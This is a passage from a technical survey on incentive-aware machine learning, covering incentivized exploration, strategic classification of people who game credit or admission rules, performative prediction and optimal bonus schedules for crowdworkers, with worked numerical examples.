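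The site can then have the third user try B whenever the second did not. By now, the site often recommends B because B has proved to be worth 1, which outweighs the risk that the user is an experiment. The third user's expected gain from following the recommendation is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.08. From the fourth user on, the site knows both values.

| User | Average value if the site publishes all results | Average value with private advice |
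|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Fourth and later | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The second user does no better than someone who picks A without advice, because the site has used all the value of its information to make one experiment acceptable.

Slivkins (2023), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, treats each exchange between learner and user as a case of *Bayesian persuasion*. An informed party commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal, and chooses the rule so that a rational listener will act as it wants. (A later section covers planners who also control how precise the information is.)

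People can be persuaded to try B only if A might turn out to be the worse choice. If A were worth either 0.8 or 0.5, it would beat B's average of 0.4 in both cases, and no advice could get anyone to try B. Even a bad result for A may not help if the options are related. For example, if traffic always slows two roads equally, a slow trip on one doesn't show whether the other is faster.

### Hiding one explorer in a crowd

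Real outcomes vary from person to person, so the learner needs many results for each option. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) collects them by hiding each explorer among people who get the best available advice. The learner first recommends A to a group of users and works out which option now looks better. It then divides later users into groups of *L*. In each group, it recommends B to one person chosen at random and the better-looking option to everyone else. Someone who is told to choose B can't tell whether they were chosen at random or B looks better.

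With enough initial results for A, this is Bayesian incentive compatible if

*L* ≥ 1 + (average value of A − average value of B) / *G*,

where the averages are the ones people expect beforehand. *G* is the probability that the results for A make B look better, times the average margin when they do. In the example, *G* is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the gap between the averages is also 0.1, so groups of two are enough. If A had only a 5% chance of being poor, *L* would have to be 38. With a 1% chance, it would have to be 198. The more confident people are in the familiar option, the fewer of them the learner can send elsewhere.

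The same trick works with almost any learning algorithm. The learner runs the algorithm on one random user per group and gives everyone else the advice that looks best. This slows learning by a factor that depends on people's prior beliefs but not on the number of users. Mansour and colleagues point out that a learner could even use this to identify the worst options, which users don't want to try.

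They also designed an algorithm that drops poor options as evidence against them builds up. For a fixed number of options, its regret grows roughly like √*T* over *T* users, the same rate as the best algorithms that can simply tell users what to choose. The earlier method of Kremer, Mansour and Perry, which fixed the amount of exploration in advance, had a regret bound of roughly *T* to the power 2/3. For a million users, the earlier bound is 10,000 and the newer one is 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the newer bound also includes a fixed amount that can be arbitrarily large if people's beliefs are strong enough.

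### Thompson sampling

Unlike these algorithms, the standard algorithm *Thompson sampling* was not built around incentives, but *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (Sellke and Slivkins, 2020) shows that it also works once it has enough data. It recommends each option with the probability that this option is the best, given the results so far.

Thompson sampling would fail at the start of the example. B is the better option exactly when it is worth 1, so the site would recommend it 40% of the time whether A had proved good or poor. Users would learn nothing about A from the recommendation, so they would stick with A for its average of 0.5. Once somebody has tried B, the site recommends whichever option is better, and everyone should follow the recommendation.

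The general proof tracks the learner's current estimate of how much better B is than A, multiplied by the current probability that B is the best option. Advice to choose B is worth following if this product is at least zero on average over everything the learner might have seen. In the example, the average is −0.04 before anyone tries B and 0.2 afterwards. New data never lower the average, because a good result for B raises both factors. So if Thompson sampling is incentive compatible for one user, it stays so for all later users. If all options look equally good beforehand, the average starts at zero and no initial data are needed.

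Otherwise, it is sufficient to have

constant × log(1/δ) / ε²

results for each option. Here δ is the smallest probability that any option is the best, and ε is the smallest average advantage of one option over another, counting cases where it is worse as zero. In the example, δ is 0.4 and ε is 0.2. If A had only a 5% chance of being poor, ε would fall to 0.092 and the learner would need almost five times as much data. The required amount doesn't depend on how many users come later.

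The learner has to fix the switch time in advance. If it switched as soon as it had enough data, users could infer from the timing how the options had performed.

Thompson sampling already has the best possible worst-case regret rate, so the only extra regret comes from collecting the initial data. In earlier methods, incentives could multiply the regret throughout. Sellke and Slivkins speed up the initial stage by using early exploration to make later exploration more frequent. When A has a 5% chance of being poor, the site can at first send only one user in 38 to B after a good result for A. But some of these experiments reveal that B is worth 1, which makes the advice "B" more attractive to the next user and allows more experiments. If the site uses every such opportunity, the chance that a user explores grows by a fifth with each user after the third, and someone is certain to have tried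 B by the eleventh user, whereas with groups of 38 it could take 76 users.

No method can avoid the delay entirely. People who choose B must on average do at least as well as they would with A. The most the learner can do is send one person to B if it is worse and all *T* people if it is better. In the 5% case, B's average shortfall is five times its average advantage, so *T* must be at least 5. For two common families of prior beliefs, the number of users needed grows only polynomially with the number of options, but exponentially with how certain people are about them. If just one option is well known and the rest are new, the exponential growth depends on how certain people are about the new options rather than about the well-known one.

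### Persuading patients to join a trial

In a clinical trial, patients usually don't know which treatment they are getting, so they decide only whether to take part. The learner also has a different aim, which is to measure every treatment accurately, including the bad ones, so ideally it would assign them evenly.

*Exploration and Incentivized Participation in Randomized Trials* (Li and Slivkins, 2022) studies how evenly a trial can assign patients to treatments when they can refuse to join. Suppose treatment A is equally likely to cure 80% or 20% of patients, while treatment B has a 40% chance of curing everyone and otherwise cures nobody. Patients can get A outside the trial, which gives them a 50% chance of a cure. An even split between A and B would give them a 45% chance, so they would refuse to join.

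The trial therefore starts with a small warm-up stage. In the main stage, each patient gets a randomly chosen treatment with probability ε and otherwise the treatment that did best in the warm-up. If the warm-up always identified the better treatment, that treatment would cure 70% of patients on average. Patients would then join if

(1 − ε) × 0.70 + ε × 0.45 ≥ 0.50,

which allows ε to be as high as 0.8. Each treatment would get at least 40% of the patients. Because the warm-up can be misleading, the mechanism uses only half as much randomisation, which leaves at least 20% for each.

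To estimate how well a treatment works, the trial divides each outcome by the probability that the patient would get that treatment, which corrects for the uneven assignment. Li and Slivkins prove that the expected squared error is at most

2*M* / (number of patients in the main stage),

where *M* is one divided by the 40% share, or 2.5. With 10,000 patients, the typical error is at most about 2.2 percentage points. The corresponding figure for an even split would be 1.4 points, if anyone agreed to join. They also prove a matching limit. Any design that doesn't adjust to new results during some fixed fraction of a large trial has a worst-case error of at least a constant times *M* divided by the number of patients. Most real trials fit this description, because they adjust at only a few planned reviews, if at all.

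The error bound holds even if outcomes change during the trial in ways nobody expected. Only the patients' willingness to join depends on their beliefs. If patients differ, the hardest type to persuade determines *M*, so a few reluctant patients can make the guarantee much worse. Knowing roughly how common each type is reduces this problem.

The warm-up can need many patients, and its data don't count towards the final estimates. The proof requires about 3,500 patients per treatment in this example, though a handful would show whether B cures everyone or nobody. But the required number doesn't grow with the size of the main stage, so paid volunteers could supply the warm-up data for a trial of any size.

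### Paying people to explore

Payment is faster than persuasion. If the second user in the first example knows nothing about A's result, a payment of 0.1 makes up for B's lower average, and the user tries B immediately. If the user knows that A is good, the payment must be 0.4, so keeping results private makes payment cheaper too. Payment also works when A is certain to beat B's average and persuasion is therefore impossible.

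However, the learner may have to pay many people, or pay them a lot when their health is at stake. Mansour and colleagues note that paid trials may attract poorer patients and discounts may attract bargain hunters, so the results may not apply to everyone else. They add that discounts and payments don't fully make up for a bad meal or a bad medical outcome.

The learner can also pay for the initial data and then rely on information to persuade later people to try uncertain options. For one common family of moderate prior beliefs, the amount of initial data Thompson sampling needs per option grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. Sellke and Slivkins suggest that a site could charge each new restaurant an entry fee to subsidise its first customers. The fee would hardly rise as more restaurants joined.

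### What users have to know and believe

All this persuasion depends on users trusting the site to follow its stated rule. If the site secretly raised *q* from 1/2 to 1, the second user would get 0.4 on average instead of 0.5 and couldn't detect the change from one piece of advice. Trust is easier to justify in clinical trials, which must set out their design in advance, than on a website, which would need an auditor or a reputation to protect.

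Users' beliefs must also roughly match what the learner assumes. Someone who thinks A has a 60% chance of being good should follow the advice only if *q* is at most 1/3. The site could set *q* to 1/3 for everyone, but it would then explore more slowly. The algorithm by Mansour and colleagues that drops poor options needs only limited knowledge of people's beliefs and allows them to differ within limits.

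Leaks are harder to handle. In *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026) consider users who each have a 50% chance of seeing all earlier results, where the learner doesn't know who has seen them. Anyone who knows that A is good will refuse to try B. If the learner only gives advice that every user would follow, it can never recommend B, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of users. It can still learn if it accepts that informed users will ignore some messages and relies on the others to explore. Chakarov and colleagues also construct cases where no message works.

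People who ignore advice may differ from those who follow it, which biases a simple comparison of the options. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning for Social Welfare Maximization under Uncertainty* (Ngo, 2024) uses the advice as an *instrumental variable*. The learner compares people by what it recommended to them and adjusts for how often they complied. In a simulation, ordinary regression's error levelled off at about 0.1, while this method's error kept falling.

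Results are harder to interpret when people have different tastes. *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2019) gives an example, restated here with two kinds of diner and a new restaurant that suits only one kind. The diners it suits would rate it 4 and the old restaurant 3, while the others would rate them 0 and 2. If the site knows which kind of diner gave a rating, one rating of the old restaurant shows whom the new one suits. If it doesn't, a 3 is equally likely whichever kind the new one suits, and nobody ever has a reason to try the new restaurant. Asking diners about their tastes after the meal solves this.

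### Withholding information, and showing some of it

Mansour and colleagues describe incentive compatibility as a kind of fairness, because nobody expects to do worse by following the advice than by ignoring it. This is a low standard. The second user would have expected 0.6 instead of 0.5 if the site had published its result, and a user sent to B after A proved good gives up 0.4 on average to benefit strangers. That may be acceptable for a restaurant meal, but it is harder to defend for a serious illness.

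Clinical trials already keep interim results from patients and doctors, because knowing them could bias the trial. Patients must still be told how the trial works before they consent. In the trial by Li and Slivkins, the secrecy is also meant to keep people willing to take part, and a patient who understood the rule could reasonably object to that. But the trial also gives the treatment that seems to work better to more patients than an even split would.

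*Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) proposes showing people reviews instead of just a recommendation. The site decides in advance which earlier users' reviews each person will see, so it can't pick the flattering ones. Anyone who sees a review also sees everything its writer saw. Readers can therefore take the reviews at face value, and don't need to share a prior or work out why the site chose those reviews.

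In the simplest version, the site splits early users into many small groups and shows them only their own group's reviews. If everyone saw every review, a few unlucky meals could put all later diners off a good restaurant. With separate groups, bad luck with one restaurant leads some groups to try the other, and the site then shows all the results to everyone who comes later. Regret grows roughly like *T* to the power 2/3. In a more elaborate version, which combines groups in several layers, regret grows at the best possible rate, roughly √*T*, and every user sees a substantial fraction of past reviews.

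This approach relies on luck to produce exploration and on people being willing to try something with no reviews. It would not help in the worked example, where A is worth the same to everyone, so each group that saw a good result would stay with A. The early groups still see less information than the site has, though they can see the evidence behind their choice.

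## People who change their own features to suit the model

When a lender or a university uses a model to judge people, those people have a reason to change the features it uses. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their home, because that number is highly correlated with success at school. Parents who find out can raise the number by buying books that nobody reads.

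Hardt and colleagues ask how accurate a public rule can be, because the school may not be able to keep its rule secret. Rules leak, outsiders can often infer them from past decisions, and the law sometimes requires disclosure.

### Moving the cutoff

They treat the problem as a leader-follower game. The learner publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and each person then picks the features that maximise

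benefit of the decision − cost of changing features.

The learner wants its decisions to match what people were like before they changed anything.

Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone with a credit score of at least 600. Approval is worth £500 to each applicant, and raising a score artificially costs £10 a point, so applicants will raise their scores by up to 50 points if that gets them approved, assuming they do so even when they would only break even. If the lender sets the cutoff at 600, everyone who started at 550 or above gets a loan. Raising the cutoff to 650 limits loans to people who started at 600 or above.

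| Original score | Cutoff of 600 | Cutoff of 650 |
|---|---|---|
| 560 | Pays £400, approved | Rejected |
| 600 | Pays nothing, approved | Pays £500, approved |
| 620 | Pays nothing, approved | Pays £300, approved |
| 650 | Pays nothing, approved | Pays nothing, approved |

The higher cutoff makes the lender as accurate as if nobody could change their score, but it leaves honest applicants worse off. An applicant with a score of 600 spends as much as the loan is worth to them on raising a score that was already good enough.

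The same method works with many features if costs are *separable*. In the simplest case, every combination of features has a score, and moving to a higher-scoring one costs the difference. People then move to the lowest-scoring combination that the rule accepts, so a cutoff on the score can do as well as any other rule. The algorithm tries the possible cutoffs on a labelled sample, counts the errors each would make after people respond, and keeps the best one. By the paper's formula, about 400,000 examples are enough to come within 10 percentage points of the best possible accuracy with 95% probability, however complicated the true pattern is. The best possible accuracy may still be low, because a cutoff on the score only helps if qualified people tend to start with higher scores.

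Separable costs are also a strong assumption. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that, under this assumption, moving between any two combinations of features is free in at least one direction. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, even if the learner knows everyone's true label.

### Training against predicted responses

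For most models, which don't have a single cutoff to shift, the learner can simulate people's responses during training. It takes a person's original features, calculates how the person would change them in response to the current model, and compares the model's decision on the changed features with the true label. It then adjusts the model, taking into account that the adjustment will also change how people respond.

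*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) uses a smooth approximation of people's responses, so that standard training methods can take them into account. In one of its tests, a model that ignored strategic behaviour was right 81% of the time on unchanged data and about 54% once people could respond, compared with 50% for guessing. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, extend this kind of training to non-linear models, where there is usually no formula for the best response.

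The responses in such tests come from an assumed cost function, not real people. Podimata writes that the field still needs a concrete application where learners could deploy these methods and compare them with others. A later section covers a field experiment on manipulation-proof scoring.

### When costs are unknown or differ

The lender had to know that people would move 50 points. If they move only 30, a cutoff of 650 wrongly rejects everyone between 600 and 619. If they move 70, it wrongly accepts everyone from 580 to 599. *Oneshot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2024) studies a learner who knows only a range of possible costs. According to Podimata, it proves that planning for one assumed cost gives no useful guarantee unless the assumption is exactly right, and it offers an algorithm that minimises the worst-case error over the range. If the lender knew only that people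 would move between 30 and 70 points, a cutoff of 650 would minimise the widest band of scores that could be misjudged.

People may also value approval differently. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* covers this case with a strategic version of the *VC dimension*, which measures how complicated a set of rules is and determines how many examples the learner needs. With separable costs, the strategic VC dimension is at most 2, so the learner needs few examples, but the examples must show people's features before they changed them.

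A lender that judges applicants one after another can learn as it goes. Podimata describes several guarantees for such learning, some of which use Stackelberg regret, a measure that accounts for people's responses to each rule. Jinshuo Dong and colleagues found conditions in 2018 under which this regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Yiling Chen, Yang Liu and Chara Podimata showed in 2020 that knowing how far people can change their features can be enough for learning. If nobody can change their score by more than 50 points, an applicant who arrives with 700 started at 650 or above, and would have passed any cutoff up to 650. They also found cases where every algorithm with low ordinary regret has high Stackelberg regret, and the reverse, so a standard learning algorithm can fail badly when people respond to its rules.

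Other researchers list the combinations of features that each person can switch to. If everyone has at most Δ options and the true rule is one of *N* candidates, an algorithm by Saba Ahmadi and colleagues makes at most a constant times Δ × log *N* mistakes. For 10 options and 1,000 candidates, that is 69 times the constant. The bound gives no guarantee if people's options are unlimited. According to Podimata's summary, work on such lists shows that any learnable set of rules remains learnable when people respond. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) proves that this is not true in general by constructing a very simple set of rules that becomes impossible to learn, even when the costs of changing features are also simple.

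Most of these results also assume that people respond in the way that is best for them. Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues showed in 2021 that standard methods can fail when people do this only approximately. In the loan example, a qualified applicant at 610 who doesn't know about the 650 cutoff, or can't raise £400, doesn't get a loan.

### Gaming and real improvement

Paying off old debts raises a credit score and also makes someone more likely to repay a new loan. Opening extra credit accounts may raise the score without making repayment more likely. A feature is *causal* if changing it changes the outcome, and otherwise it is a *proxy*. Giving weight to causal features encourages people to improve, while giving weight to proxies rewards them for gaming the rule.

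Ordinary data don't show which features are causal. Students from wealthier families may get higher test scores and also do better at university for other reasons, so test scores can predict success even if preparing for the test does nothing for their later work. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt proved in 2020 that designing a rule that rewards improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause which.

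Past changes to the rule can supply the missing information. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) uses them as an instrumental variable, much as the previous section used random recommendations. Suppose a university varies the weight it gives to school grades and test scores. When it gives school grades more weight, applicants' average school grade rises by 0.2 points and their later university grade by 0.1. Raising the school grade by one point therefore raises the university grade by half a point. When the university gives test scores more weight, scores rise by 40 points but university grades stay the same, so the test score is only a proxy.

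When several features change together, the learner regresses the features on the rules and the outcomes on the rules, then combines the results to estimate the causal effect of each feature. This works if the rule influences the features, if it affects outcomes only through those features, and if the university doesn't choose the rule to suit particular applicants. The second condition fails if, for example, a car insurer's pricing rule makes people drive more safely in ways the insurer can't observe, because the rule then affects accidents through behavior that the measured features don't capture.

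Harris and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants modelled on data from 1,000 real students. In the simulation, test scores had no effect on university grades, but ordinary regression estimated that 100 extra points on the test would raise the university grade by 0.05, and more data did not correct this. The new method's error shrank towards zero at a rate of 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of applicants. The rule has to vary enough for the method to work well, and if the variance of its weights is halved, the university needs about four times as many applicants for the same guarantee.

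The theory assumes that effects are linear and that applicants know the rule and respond to it rationally. It also assumes that the university sees every applicant's later grades, but a real university would see only those of the students it admitted.

### Linear rules that allow for improvement

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, study rules that accept people whose weighted sum of features reaches a cutoff. Each feature has a fixed cost per unit, so people change whichever one raises their total most cheaply, and stop when they reach the cutoff. If every change were gaming, the learner should raise the cutoff by

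β × (largest value of *w*/α among the features),

where β is the value of being accepted, *w* a feature's weight and α its cost per unit. In the loan example this is 500 × 1/10 = 50 points.

The paper assumes instead that people who change their features become as likely to succeed as people who had those features from the start. With a single feature, the best cutoff lies between the cutoff that ignores people's responses and the one that treats every response as gaming. Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly, and the chance of repaying rises along a logistic curve, from 50% at a score of 600 to 88% at 640. The best cutoff is about 640. People who started between 590 and 640 move up to it, and 88% of them repay.

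When there are several features, the learner finds such a rule by estimating the chance of success from old data, then training on simulated responses in which people who change their features may also become qualified. If the relationship between the features and success is already known, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of features. If the relationship has to be estimated, errors in the estimate add to the bound on the rule's error. When it can't be estimated well, the learner can use the rule that treats every change as gaming. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this rule is at least as accurate as the best rule that ignores people's responses.

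In tests on four existing datasets and one synthetic one, their method had the lowest error on all but one. On American census data about income, it misjudged 6.4% of people, compared with 19.5% for a method that treats every change as gaming and 40.6% for a standard classifier. On another income dataset, treating every change as gaming did slightly better (15.5% against 15.8%). The tests simulated people's responses and sampled their new outcomes, so they don't show whether real people would improve. The central assumption also fails for the attic full of books, because buying books doesn't give a child what growing up with them does.

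### What happens when the learner keeps retraining

Many learners retrain the model when the data change. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study when repeated retraining converges. They assume only that each model leads to a particular distribution of data, and don't model people's costs and benefits. Their framework covers strategic classification and also predictions that affect outcomes directly. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

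A model is *stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Suppose that changing the model's parameters by one unit shifts the data by at most ε, and that shifting the data by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at most β. A one-unit change in the parameters then changes the slope by at most εβ. If the curvature of the loss is at least γ, its minimum moves by at most εβ/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of at least 1,000.

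Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if the data respond too strongly to the model, or if the loss isn't curved or smooth enough. Suppose a road becomes congested whenever a navigation app predicts a congestion risk below 50%, and stays clear otherwise. The retrained model then alternates between predicting 0% and 100% forever. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some losses without this curvature, under a different assumption about how the data shift.

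A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has lower error when each is tested on the data that results from its own use. A stable model may not be optimal in this sense. Perdomo and colleagues give an example, adapted here to the bank. Half of the bank's borrowers look risky and half look safe. If the bank predicted a 50% chance of default for everyone, 70% of the risky-looking borrowers and 30% of the safe-looking ones would default. For each percentage point that the bank raises or lowers its prediction for a group from 50%, that group's true default rate rises or falls by 0.2 points.

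| Model | Prediction for risky-looking borrowers | Share of them who default | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trained model | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions come true, so the bank sees no reason in its data to look for a better one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. The optimal model exaggerates the differences between borrowers, which makes their behaviour easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. Steering reduces the bank's error, but more of the risky-looking borrowers default.

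If the data respond only weakly to the model, the stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* is how quickly the loss changes with the data. Harris and colleagues note that when the data respond more strongly, a stable model can even have the highest possible error. Retraining isn't enough to find the optimal model, because data collected under one model don't generally show how people would respond to another. The learner has to try different models or estimate how the data respond. The basic theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which may not be true when people plan over many rounds.

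The lender in the first example would also stop short of its best cutoff. With a cutoff of 600, nearly everyone who gathers exactly at the cutoff started below it, so the lender raises it. If scores are spread evenly, the lender keeps raising it until about 625, when half the people at the cutoff are qualified. The lender then has no reason in the data to go further, although 650 would be more accurate. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) points out that stopping early puts less of a burden on applicants.

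### Who bears the cost

Milli and colleagues define the *social burden* of a rule as the average cost to qualified people of being accepted. They prove that, under broad assumptions about costs, a learner can't improve on the accuracy of the non-strategic cutoff (600 in the example) without increasing this burden. They also show that the burden can be greater for disadvantaged groups. Suppose qualified applicants' scores are spread evenly from 600 to 700, and raising a score costs £10 a point in group A and £15 in group B.

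| Cutoff | Burden on group A | Burden on group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| 625 | £31 | £47 | £16 |
| 650 | £125 | £188 | £63 |

If group B's costs are κ times group A's, the gap is (κ − 1) times group A's burden, so it widens as the learner protects itself against gaming. At a cutoff of 650, people in group B who start between 600 and 616 also miss out on the loan entirely, because reaching the cutoff would cost them more than the loan is worth to them.

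Groups with the same costs can still have unequal burdens. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Raising the cutoff therefore widens the gap between the two groups' burdens. The researchers assumed a cost per point rather than measuring what people spend.

Milli and colleagues recommend that learners weigh the burden as well as accuracy, and choose a cutoff between the two extremes. An aid agency after a disaster, for instance, can't let false claims use up its supplies, but it also shouldn't make victims spend a lot to prove their need. A university might drop an entrance test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars and barely improves its decisions.

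Subsidies for the disadvantaged group can backfire because the learner responds to them. Suppose the lender starts with a compromise cutoff of 640. It wrongly accepts people from group A who started between 590 and 599, and wrongly rejects people from group B who started between 600 and 606. A subsidy then lowers group B's cost to £10 a point, and the lender raises the cutoff to 650 and judges everyone correctly. An applicant who starts at 630 used to pay £100 in group A and £150 in group B. Both now pay £200, but the people in group B whom the lender wrongly rejected can now get loans. Podimata reports that in 2019 Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan found cases where a subsidy makes everyone worse off.

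In 2023 Andrew Estornell and colleagues found that models trained to equalise outcomes between groups sometimes became less fair than ordinary models once people changed their features in response. This happened when the models equalised outcomes by rejecting more of the advantaged group instead of accepting more of the disadvantaged one.

If some people can game the model more easily than others, the learner can reduce their advantage by giving weight only to causal features. Harris and colleagues prove that two people with similar causal features, and a similar ability to improve them, then get similar predictions, even if one is much better at gaming. Someone who finds real improvement harder, for example because they have less time to study, will still get a lower prediction.

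## Adjusting incentives over time as an optimal control problem

The lender in the previous section could find its best cutoff only by trying several and watching how applicants responded. A learner that buys data every week can do the same with its payments. This week's bonus affects both this week's labels and what the learner finds out about its workers, which affects how well it can set next week's bonus. Optimal control is a way to choose bonuses that takes both effects into account.

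### State, control, transition and cost

The *state* is the learner's posterior over whether each worker is skilled and how strongly each responds to pay. The *control* is the next payment or task. In the *transition* from this week's beliefs to next week's, workers respond to the payment according to their characteristics, and the learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The *cost* is the harm from prediction errors plus the payments.

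Let *b*(θ) be the probability that the workers are of type θ, *a* the payment and *y* what the learner observes. The new belief is

*b′*(θ) = *b*(θ) × Pr(*y* given θ and *a*) / *K*,

where *K* makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The payment appears in this formula because it affects how much an observation reveals. If the pay is too low for anyone to make an effort, good and bad workers hand in similar work, and the learner's beliefs hardly change.

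The best policy satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

*V*ₜ(*b*) = minimum over *a* of [expected error cost + expected payment + expected *V*ₜ₊₁(*b′*)].

Here *V*ₜ(*b*) is the lowest expected total cost from week *t* onwards, starting from belief *b*. The best payment minimises this week's cost plus the lowest cost the learner can expect afterwards, given what it will know by then. There are no costs after the last week, so the learner can solve that week first and work backwards. If there is no last week, it multiplies the final term by a *discount factor* below 1, which makes later costs count for less.

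### Paying more early to find out who is reliable

Suppose a learner hires one worker for two weeks. Careless labelling costs the learner £100 a week in errors, and careful labelling costs £20. At the end of each week, the learner checks a few labels. Careful work passes the check 90% of the time, and careless work passes 20% of the time. The learner can offer a £50 bonus for passing.

A reliable worker would pay £30 to avoid being careful for a week. The bonus raises such a worker's expected pay by 0.7 × £50 = £35, so they take care. An unreliable worker is careless whatever the pay. The learner thinks there is a 20% chance that the worker is reliable. Assume also that workers think only about the current week's bonus. (The next section covers people who plan ahead.)

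Without a bonus, nobody takes care and the week costs the learner £100. With a bonus, a reliable worker costs £65 (£45 in expected pay and £20 in errors), and an unreliable one costs £110 (£10 in expected pay and £100 in errors). If the worker has a 20% chance of being reliable, the expected cost with a bonus is £101, so the bonus isn't worth offering for one week alone. The chance would have to be above 22%.

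With two weeks to go, the learner should offer it anyway. The table shows what happens in the second week.

| Result of the first check | Probability | Chance that the worker is reliable | Best choice in week two | Expected cost in week two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 34% | 53% | Offer the bonus | £86 |
| Fail | 66% | 3% | No bonus | £100 |

The second week now costs £95.30 on average, and the two weeks together cost £196.30 instead of £200. The learner overpays by £1 in the first week and saves £4.70 in the second. It has to offer the bonus to get information about the worker, because without a bonus both kinds of worker are careless and the learner can't use the check to tell them apart. With two weeks left, the bonus is worth offering whenever the chance that the worker is reliable is above about 15%.

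In this example, one number describes the learner's belief. Ten such workers require ten numbers, and using a grid of 100 values for each number gives 10²⁰ combinations. If each worker could have ten levels of skill and ten of responsiveness, the belief about a single worker would take 99 numbers. Learners therefore usually replace the full posterior with a short summary and look for a good policy by trial and error.

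### Inferring quality and learning the pay scale

Hu and colleagues did this in the 2018 system mentioned in the introduction. For each yes-or-no label, a worker receives

payment = *a* × (score − 0.5) + fixed fee,

where *a* is the pay scale for that round.

The score comes from *Gibbs sampling*. A program starts with random guesses at all the true labels. It then repeatedly goes through the tasks, redrawing each label according to its probability given the workers' answers and the current guesses for the other tasks. Workers who agree with the guesses on those other tasks get more weight. After discarding the early rounds, the program scores each answer by the share of the remaining draws for that task that match it. A worker who guesses scores 0.5 on average and earns only the fixed fee.

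Suppose effort costs a worker *c* per task and raises their chance of being right from 0.5 to *P*. If the inferred labels are accurate, effort raises the expected payment by *a* × (*P* − 0.5). It is therefore worthwhile if

*a* > *c* / (*P* − 0.5).

A worker who made the effort and then reversed the answers would score below 0.5, so reporting honestly is also best. This makes honest effort an equilibrium, but the rule isn't strategyproof, because the inferred labels would be wrong if most of the other workers lied. The proof also requires many tasks and enough good workers. The product of (2*P*)² over all the workers must be at least the number of tasks. For 100 tasks, that takes four workers who are right 90% of the time, or 13 who are right 60% of the time.

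Over many rounds, a worker might give up some pay now to trick the learner into choosing a higher pay scale later. Hu and colleagues prove that this can't work if the available pay scales are far enough apart, because moving to a higher scale then adds more to the wage bill than one worker's false reports could add to the apparent benefit.

If we use the settings of the paper's simulations and assume that both answers are equally common, the condition on pay scales holds with ten workers only for discount factors below about 0.75. With twenty workers, it holds up to about 0.999, because each worker's influence on the inferred labels shrinks exponentially as the number of workers grows. The theorem also assumes that the learner has correctly learned the long-run value of each pay scale.

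The reinforcement learning algorithm's only inputs are the workers' average estimated accuracy in the last round and the last pay scale, so it can't distinguish ten workers who are right 70% of the time from five who are right 90% of the time and five who guess. In 80% of rounds, it picks the pay scale it estimates to be best, and in the rest it picks one at random.

Hu and colleagues tested the new inference method on real judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, mixed with random labels. Standard methods overestimated accuracy by as much as 0.45, and the new method's bias was much smaller. The researchers tested the pay policy on three kinds of simulated worker. The table shows the learner's total utility (the value of accurate labels minus payments) over 28 rounds.

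| Simulated workers | Best fixed pay scale | Learned policy | Best schedule from an exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose what pays best | 27.6 | 27.2 | 27.8 |
| Usually choose what pays better | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.3 |
| Gradually shift to what has paid well | 11.7 | 15.7 | 17.5 |

Adjusting the pay helped only with workers who were themselves learning. Fully rational workers found effort worthwhile at any pay scale above 0.05, and the lowest available was 0.1, so there was little to learn about them. The algorithm found a good policy within 100 runs of 28 rounds, or 2,800 rounds in total. At one round a week, that would take more than 50 years, so an algorithm used with real workers would have to do most of its training in simulation.

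Later researchers have looked for guarantees on how fast the learner improves. *When the Agent Learns Too* (2023) studies a setting where the participant is still discovering their own preferences and the learner sees the participant's choices but not their rewards. It bounds the learner's regret without assuming how the participant learns. Hao and Duan's method of using influence as a reward, described earlier, also has a regret bound.

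### Learning what people want while steering them

Suppose a learner wants a worker to label for 5 hours a week. The worker supplies *x* hours when the hourly rate is θ₁ + θ₂*x*. In fact θ₁ is 6 and θ₂ is 2, but the learner knows only the form of the equation. It offers £10 an hour and gets 2 hours, but θ₁ = 8 and θ₂ = 1 would produce the same response. If the learner assumes those values, it offers £13 an hour and gets only 3.5 hours. The two responses together identify the true values, so the learner can now offer £16 an hour and get 5 hours.

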